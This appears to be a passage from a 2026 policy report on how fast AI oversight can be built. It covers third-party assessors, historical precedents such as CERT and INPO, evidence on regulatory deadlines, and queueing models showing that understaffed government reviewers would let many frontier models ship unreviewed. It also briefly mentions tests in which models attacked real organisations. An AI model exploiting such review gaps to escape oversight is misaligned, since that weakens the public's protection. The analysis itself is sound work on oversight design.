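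In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. By then OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements had both reached the staffing stage, and Anthropic's was clearly operating, because METR's work there had produced a report. Anthropic's redactions make the report less useful for coordination, because rivals and officials who read the public version have to take much of it on trust.

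These arrangements were quick because each needed the consent of only two organisations, and the evaluators had worked with the companies before.

The last case of unplanned coordination concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they found in it. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to Faisal, when the companies accepted their December deadlines, they and the White House said that recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography.

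On 5 December, day 242, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause.

The contact channel worked in this case. Two rivals told the government about a danger and agreed on a public statement within days of the first press reports. But there was no published rule on who should be told of such a discovery, how long the companies should keep it secret or when research should stop. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and companies could make the same discoveries. Officials and companies had to settle that disagreement when they already had the findings.

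The June order would not have helped much, even with a finished framework, because its reviews begin when a model is on its way to release. The weaknesses were research findings, which a company can make with a model it never intends to sell. The government knew about the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them.

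## What deadlines did in other fields

Governments and industries have often had to build institutions quickly, usually just after something went wrong. Some still work decades later. The successful ones mostly began with very little power and took years to gain the rest, so they are better evidence that a mechanism can be started within months than that it can be finished in that time.

### Four quick starts

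| Body | What prompted it | First sign of operation | Time between them | Power at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Internet worm, 2 November 1988 | First emergency call, 6 December 1988 | 34 days | Advice and contacts |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Line opened, 30 August 1963 | 10 months | Carrying messages |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Three Mile Island accident, 28 March 1979 | Plant evaluations, 1980 | At least 9 months | Pressure from other utilities |
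| UK AI Safety Institute | Government plan for a taskforce, 24 April 2023 | First published model tests, May 2024 | 13 months | Testing with companies' consent |

The fastest of these began with the Morris worm, a program that copied itself to about 6,000 computers on the early internet. Two researchers at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, spent 72 hours coordinating the universities that were trying to stop it. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), neither wanted to do that again, and one of them, Bill Scherlis, wrote a memo proposing a permanent team. Twelve days after the worm appeared, a DARPA official ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to put the team there.

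DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December. That night a federal laboratory called to say that someone was breaking into its computers, and CERT spent ten days on the case.

CERT could open within weeks because there was little to build. DARPA already sponsored the Software Engineering Institute, which had suitable staff. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) strongly emphasized a network of contacts among technical experts, site managers, companies and officials. CERT could help a laboratory find an intruder but couldn't order anyone to repair a computer.

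Other parts took much longer. In June 1989 GAO was still calling for a security focal point, which the internet's management lacked. Other organisations had set up response teams, and an attack that October, the "Wank worm", showed how badly the teams communicated. They formed a joint body, FIRST, in 1990 to deal with this, according to FIRST's history.

Confidentiality rules took even longer to develop. CERT/CC (2000) didn't announce until October 2000 that it would normally publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. The policy didn't settle who could see a flaw before publication. InternetNews' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that the researcher David Litchfield stopped reporting flaws to CERT because it had told paying sponsors about his findings before patches were available. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, opened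 in 2026 with similar questions unanswered.

CERT's early gaps did not stop the idea from spreading. By 2015 there were 316 computer response teams in 69 countries.

The Washington–Moscow hotline was also a modest project. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take hours to arrive. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct link on 20 June 1963 and opened it 71 days later. They could build on proposals for better links between leaders that diplomats had made before the crisis. The first hotline carried text over a pair of teleprinter circuits, so leaders couldn't mishear each other or react to a tone of voice.

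The Moscow–Washington hotline had its first serious test in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, later recalled that the American end of the line stopped at the Pentagon, and that he had to have it extended to the White House while the Soviet premier waited. If he remembered correctly, the line had been open for almost four years before anyone noticed that it didn't reach the president. Operators had constantly sent test messages, but these did not rehearse a crisis.

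### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the closest precedent for the industry-funded AI body that Hassabis wants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission said in October 1979 that the nuclear industry should set and police its own standards of excellence. American utilities founded INPO that December.

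INPO sends teams of engineers to examine each plant. It shares its grades with the utilities' chief executives but not with the public, and it has no legal power to close a plant. It relies mostly on shame and on the utilities' self-interest, since another bad accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Insurers also take its assessments into account.

That wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in March 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained to the company's board, and top executives left. Although INPO was founded within nine months, it needed about eight years, and a regulator with the power to close plants, to force a change of leadership at a stubborn member.

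The industry's unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement, because the government also tightened its rules over the same period.

An AI version may have a harder time because AI companies compete more directly. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor safely. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and details of how they train models safely can also reveal how they make those models perform well.

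### Britain's taskforce

The British government announced its AI taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. When he arrived, the department had one researcher who specialised in frontier AI. By the end of October, the taskforce reported that its research team had 150 years of combined experience. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, a little over six months after the first announcement.

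Hiring was quick because the funding was already in place, as was a chair who knew the people he wanted to hire. The summit also gave everyone a deadline that ministers would have been embarrassed to miss.

Governments were slower to get access to models. Companies had agreed at the summit to let governments test models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most leading companies had not yet done so. The institute published its first test results the following month, without naming the models. By November 2024 it was publishing results jointly with its American counterpart, including those from their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, was running the cybersecurity tests that recorded models attacking real organisations in July 2026.

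A government can build a competent testing team in about six months if it pays for one, but in this case it needed roughly another year to get regular access to unreleased models. That access still depends on companies' consent. Parliament could have changed that but had not by late 2026, which suggests that setting up a voluntary arrangement quickly doesn't necessarily lead to a law soon afterward.

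### The quick failures

All four of these bodies are famous because they lasted. People rarely write about bodies that were announced after a disaster and abandoned a year later, so we can learn little from a list of successful quick starts about how often quick starts succeed.

In January 1946, less than six months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to put nuclear weapons and energy under international control. Its members had agreed quickly to create the commission, but not on what it should do. The United States wanted inspections and penalties in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The commission was deadlocked within a year, and the UN dissolved it in 1952.

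A deadline can also fail without producing any institution. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act gave the Coast Guard one year to set standards for devices that warn a crew when a tank is leaking. In 2000, environmental groups were still in court trying to get those standards.

A fair test would list every body that governments or industries promised within, say, six months of a disaster, and check how many were working five years later. It would also need a comparison with bodies that took longer, since slow projects fail too. Without that list, the four successes show only that a body built quickly can have lasting value, especially when few parties have to agree and the first version requires little of anyone.

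### Three months faster, a year late

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying many deadlines at once. American rulemaking suits this because agencies leave dated records of every rule. In *Deadlines in administrative law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) assembled data on federal rules from the late 1980s to 2003. They looked at deadlines that Congress writes into statutes and those that courts impose, often after an agency has missed a statutory deadline. Congress set deadlines for about 8% of rulemakings, and the Environmental Protection Agency had the most.

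Agency rules with deadlines took about 100 days less than others on average, a saving of roughly a fifth of the 511-day average for all rules. But agencies met the deadline in only 27% of cases, according to figures from a study in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) reports that they finished 386 days late on average, and 508 days late for the more significant rules.

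The gain might be larger than it looks, because Congress tends to set deadlines for important rules, which are often the hardest to write. It might also be smaller, if legislators set deadlines on subjects that agencies already planned to address first. Statistical controls can only partly correct for either bias.

Some deadlines were never realistic. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act called on agencies to write more than 400 rules, within a year by Wu's account, and many were badly late. The R Street Institute's *Study* counted over 1,400 missed rulemaking deadlines between 1995 and 2014. It attributed them to unrealistic demands from Congress and the lack of consequences for late agencies.

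Deadlines also affected public consultation. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines were more often "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Courts sometimes accept a very tight deadline as a reason for skipping the usual consultation, though the Congressional Research Service notes that a deadline alone isn't sufficient. An agency that wants to avoid consultation might therefore welcome a short deadline.

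An agency working to a deadline can't count on judges to review the rule itself less strictly. Gersen and O'Connell write that some courts do relax their review in these cases, but Wu searched 103 federal appeals decisions and found only two that might have done so. Wu proposes lighter review as a reward for agencies that finish on time. That could well persuade agencies to hurry, but people who had lost their chance to comment would also lose some protection in court.

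### Penalties for lateness

Congress can also make agencies hurry with a hammer provision, a specific consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate certain methods of disposing of hazardous waste by a set date, after which any methods the agency hadn't regulated would become illegal. In 1990 it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 24 months to finish its rules on food labels, after which the agency's own draft would become law.

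The FDA substantially met the labelling deadline, although it habitually missed others. A hammer makes one job urgent without giving the agency more staff, and a case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the FDA met the deadline by neglecting other duties and leaving decisions to more junior staff. The study also found that the agency arguably had too little time for some of the science.

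A fallback rule that takes effect when an agency misses its deadline solves the problem of a deadline that nobody enforces. For example, a law on AI incidents could say that if an agency hasn't issued its own reporting rule within a year, California's 15-day reporting deadline applies nationally. Companies would know the default in advance, and opponents of the agency's rule would gain nothing by stalling.

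Several studies suggest that hurried rules also get less scrutiny. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews two of them. McLaughlin and Ellig found that the White House spent less time reviewing rules with deadlines. Shapiro and Morrall scored the quality of about ten years of the Environmental Protection Agency's economic analyses, including whether they discussed alternatives, and found that analyses given more time scored higher. These studies measure paperwork, though, and a rule with a thin analysis can still work well.

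Speed doesn't always reduce quality. In Senegal, a reform gave judges four months to complete the pre-trial stage of a case and let them cut back on formalities that added little. This shortened the stage by 46 days, from 157, with no measurable harm to the decisions. Croatian judges, by contrast, mostly just had annual targets to meet, which court presidents monitored every month. They rushed to close cases in the last days of each month, and people were about 9% more likely to appeal against those rulings.

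### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The best-known evidence that deadlines can be dangerous comes from medicine. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for quicker decisions. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, and the fees covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on reviews that year.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with other drugs. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the rest. A drug counted as having a severe problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

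The FDA objected at once, saying it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That is hard to reconcile with the study, whose revised version put only 88 of 314 drugs in the near-deadline group. The two sides may have defined "near" differently.

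KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter published corrected figures in July. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had severe problems, compared with 5% of the other 226. The rate was therefore three times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, down from nearly five times in the original figures. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" in its own records. The journal also published a letter from an FDA economist, Clark Nardinelli. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

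These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If two of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 7. The finding held up after its first correction, but it depends on so few drugs that disputes over individual ones matter.

It's also unclear how much of the gap came from haste. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, so the drugs still under review near the deadline are likely to be the doubtful ones, which might have caused more trouble however long the review took. Drugs approved just after the deadline would be a fairer comparison, because many of them were probably doubtful too.

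Porat reports that later work by Carpenter and Justin Grimmer supports the worry about haste. They found that under deadlines the FDA spent less time on analysis and was more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected. Neither finding accounts for the patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner, so the findings don't show that the FDA should have taken longer over every drug.

Experience with deadlines in other fields suggests caution about any review that must end on a set day, including reviews under the 30-day limit in the June order. A testing agency could reduce the pressure by having a third option besides approval and refusal, such as allowing a limited release while it finishes particular tests.

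### A small model of when to start

How fast to act depends on how much harm delay and mistakes would each do. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how to weigh the two.

Suppose each month without a mechanism costs c, in any unit of harm. Starting early also has a cost, because a hurried design has defects. If the designers did no work at all, the defects would cost D. After T months of design they cost D·e^(−T/τ), where τ (the Greek letter tau) measures how slowly the designers find and remove them. Every τ months, the remaining cost of the defects falls by about 63%. The total cost is

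cT + D·e^(−T/τ).

Another month of design is worthwhile as long as it removes more than c worth of defects. At time T, the designers are removing them at a rate of (D/τ)·e^(−T/τ) per month. Setting that equal to c gives the best time to start:

T = τ·ln(D/(cτ)).

This works when D is greater than cτ. Otherwise even the first month of design causes more loss than it prevents, and the mechanism should start at once.

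With τ = 6 months and D = 100, the best date depends heavily on the cost of waiting. The table also gives the total cost of two fixed timetables.

| Cost of waiting per month (c) | Best design time | Total cost at the best time | Total cost after 2 months | Total cost after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 17 months | 23 | 74 | 23 |
| 5 | About 7 months | 66 | 82 | 95 |
| 10 | About 3 months | 91 | 92 | 185 |

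A two-month deadline is almost ideal if each month of waiting does 10 units of harm, but if each month does only 1 unit, it leads to more than three times as much total harm as necessary. An 18-month build does poorly in the opposite case, when waiting does 10 units of harm a month. People who disagree about deadlines may therefore agree about how institutions work and differ only about how much harm is likely in the next few months.

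When mistakes are easy to repair, D is smaller and the best date is earlier. With c at 5, halving D from 100 to 50 moves the date from about seven months to about three, and with D at 25 the mechanism should start immediately. A list of emergency contacts has a small D because someone can correct a wrong number the same afternoon. A licensing system has a much larger D because companies will build their businesses around its errors and defend them in court. In the model, the best date therefore depends on the mechanism, even if everyone agrees on the danger.

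The formula probably makes waiting look too useful. It assumes that designers find defects by thinking about them, but CERT learned from a real attack that response teams communicated badly, and the British institute learned how AI models misbehave by testing them. When most of the learning comes from operation, extra months of design remove few defects, and a small trial is better than a long design phase. The formula also keeps c constant. If the danger is growing, a start date that looked sensible in January may be much too late by June.

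The number of announcements matters only if it raises c, the harm from waiting. Ten new models would barely change c if they could do no more than existing ones and gave no new group of people access to dangerous abilities. A single model like Mythos could raise c from 1 to 5, which would move the best start date from 17 months away to 7.

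## How often models can be reviewed

The decision about when to open a testing office is made once, but the office then has to keep up with new models. The number of releases matters much more for this ongoing work than for choosing the opening date, because even harmless models take up testers' time if the rules cover them.

### Four reviews at once

A formula from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the workload. The average number of reviews in progress, L, equals the number of models arriving per day, λ (the Greek letter lambda), multiplied by the days each review takes, W:

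L = λW.

Segreto's count includes 23 flagship releases in the first half of 2026, or about one every eight days. If each had taken 30 days to review, testers would have had an average of 3.8 models under review at a time.

| Length of review | Reviews in progress if every flagship is covered | If one in five is covered |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 90 days | 11.4 | 2.3 |

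Reviewing one flagship model in five instead of all of them saves more work than cutting each review from 90 days to 30. The definition of a covered frontier model therefore largely determines how many testers the government needs. The law firm DWT points out that because the June order's threshold is classified, officials may be able to widen or narrow their reviews without public notice. An overloaded office could raise the threshold, and outsiders would not learn that some models were no longer being reviewed.

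The workload also depends on what counts as a new model. Anthropic's four models from the 5.5 batch could need four reviews or one. OpenAI's June plan for federal law would set thresholds for when a later version needs a fresh evaluation, which would reduce the number of reviews. Including internal models would add to the workload, and covering Anthropic's three known unreleased models of 2026 as well as its five released ones would have meant 60% more reviews.

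CAISI would do much of this testing. The budget the Institute for Progress wants for it works out at about $457,000 per person. At that rate, CAISI's existing $15 million pays for about 33 people. If all of them worked only on reviews, four simultaneous reviews could have eight or nine people each, and eleven could have three each. The NSA has its own testers for cyber capabilities, so CAISI would not have to do all the testing.

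According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. That would pay for nearly 220 people on the same assumption. The institute expects the computing needed for tests to be comparatively cheap. But hiring experts and setting up computers that can handle classified material take time, so a bigger budget would not immediately produce more reviews.

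### How 90 days became 30

The 30-day limit in the June order was negotiated. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Companies pushed for 14 days, according to press reports cited in The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised the president, worried that a voluntary review could become compulsory.

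Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before it was due. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Sacks and AI companies had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome. But executives at several of the largest companies told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump approved the 30-day version on 1 June, after deciding that enough of the industry would accept it.

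The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only one other notable change, which gave a consulting role to the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI.

These accounts cover how long companies were willing to wait, but not how long it takes to test a model properly. Thirty days may be plenty of time for a cyber test but too little for a biological one. Officials could time a few real reviews before setting the limit.

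The 30 days also cover only the government's access to the model. The order does not limit how long trusted partners can then have it before the public does. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise customers to prepare for possible delays.

Other governments may also want to test models. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that one objection to the May draft was that 90 days of American access might stop companies from sharing a model with allies who wanted to run their own safety tests. If three governments each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, the company would wait 90 days, the period Trump had rejected. If they tested at the same time, it would wait 30 days, and each government would still do the same amount of work.

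A long review delays each model's release but doesn't make releases less frequent, as long as testers keep up. In early 2026 Anthropic released a flagship model about every 29 days. With a 90-day review, about three models would have been under review at once, and customers would have received each one three months late, but still one about every 29 days. A review gives defenders time to prepare for each model, but it does little to slow progress inside the company, where staff can keep using the model during the review.

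### When time runs out

Under the June order, a developer can go ahead when the 30 days are over. OpenAI's plan would require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models reach the public, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a review "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and so would constrain developers least when CAISI is busiest.

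A second formula shows how serious this could be. Suppose that each review takes one team the full 30 days, that the legal deadline is also 30 days, and that models arrive at random. A model that arrives when every team is busy will then reach its deadline without a finished review. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang solved the same problem for telephone callers who find every line engaged. With c teams and an average load of a = λW, the share of models that miss out is

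B = (aᶜ/c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!).

| Review teams | Models without a finished review if every flagship is covered | If one in five is covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 43% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% |
| 3 | 43% | 3% |
| 6 | 10% | Under 1% |

With three teams and an average load of 3.8, companies would release more than four in ten models without a full review. Real releases may bunch together more than random ones, since companies watch each other's launches, and that would raise the share. But a team that started late could still do part of a review, which might catch the most obvious problems.

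An office that rarely misses a deadline needs a lot of spare capacity. If three teams covered one flagship model in five, they would spend only about a quarter of their time reviewing models. A budget committee might consider this wasteful, though the testers could spend the rest of their time writing new tests.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when a review runs late, instead of granting automatic permission. Developers benefit from an understaffed CAISI if late reviews lapse. An extension would hold up their products, which would give them a reason to support more funding from Congress.

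A single extension of, say, 14 days would help in a busy month, but it wouldn't fix a permanent shortage of review teams. Three teams could finish about 18 reviews in half a year while 23 models arrived. If the teams were already busy at the start, about five models would be waiting at the end, and the last of them would wait around seven weeks for its review to begin.

OpenAI's plan also includes periodic checks by private assessors certified by CAISI. The institute doubts that private assessors are necessary, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them itself. But five companies can produce many models, and the institute accepts that a mixed system may make sense as versions and internal uses multiply.

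### A wait before the next model

The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed on 30 November would apply earlier, before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend it. The rule would limit the model's use in research, not its sale to customers. Anthropic chose a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei said the company might lengthen that wait.

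Judging by its 2026 releases, Anthropic produces a significant new model about every 52 days. By Little's law, a 60-day wait would put slightly more than one model off limits to its researchers at any time, so they would always be working with an older one. With a 14-day wait, they would be using an older model only about a quarter of the time.

Two attempts to model the effect give fairly small delays. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are medians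 from very wide ranges.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Like Lifland's estimate, this one comes from the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't independent support for Lifland's. Both results are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing.

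Critics were harsher about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland is less critical because even a short wait lets a company practise the technique.

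The time gained from a delay may be worth more than the models imply if someone uses it. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. But Amodei says the delay also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A 60-day wait could likewise allow a complete 30-day review and leave another month for repairs. The review would then come before the model began improving its successor, when it would be most useful against accidents inside the company. A 14-day wait would cover less than half of such a review. Someone inside the company would have to check that researchers respect either kind of wait, because outsiders can't see which model wrote a piece of training code.

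### Rules that need updating

Tests can become outdated faster than laws change. If an agency had written METR's tasks into a regulation, it would have needed to amend the regulation as soon as Opus 4.6 came out, because too few of the tasks were long enough to test that model.

Legislators can avoid this by separating the duty from the technical details. The duty might be to test every covered model for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and give the results to an agency, and it could stay the same for a decade. A technical annex would list the current tests, the scores that cause concern and the threshold for coverage, and the agency could revise it several times a year.

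The EU uses several layers of this kind. The AI Act sets the duties, and the Commission can change the computing threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models without new legislation, though Parliament and the member states have three months to object. Under the code of practice, developers should assess their own safety frameworks at least once a year and generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. At the 2025 rate of one record every 56 days, the best public model would change about three times in six months.

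A binding American annex would be harder to revise because, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, each change would generally have to go through public comment. Agencies can change the June order's threshold much faster, but outsiders get no say.

Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the date of each change, the kinds of capability it affects and the reasons for it. Non-binding guidance could change every quarter this way, but any score that was enough to block a release would go through the slower process.

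Frequent revision also gives power to whoever writes the annex, and large developers have the most experts to send to every meeting. The institute warns that a neutral law is in effect an industry regime if industry writes its benchmarks. It recommends published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say over the text.

Annual audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, suit things that change slowly. An auditor can check whether a company protects its model weights, reports incidents and follows its own testing procedures. But at its early-2026 pace, Anthropic would release about a dozen flagship models between annual audits. An audit in January might find that a company had skipped its tests on a new model the previous March, but by then customers could have been using the model for ten months.
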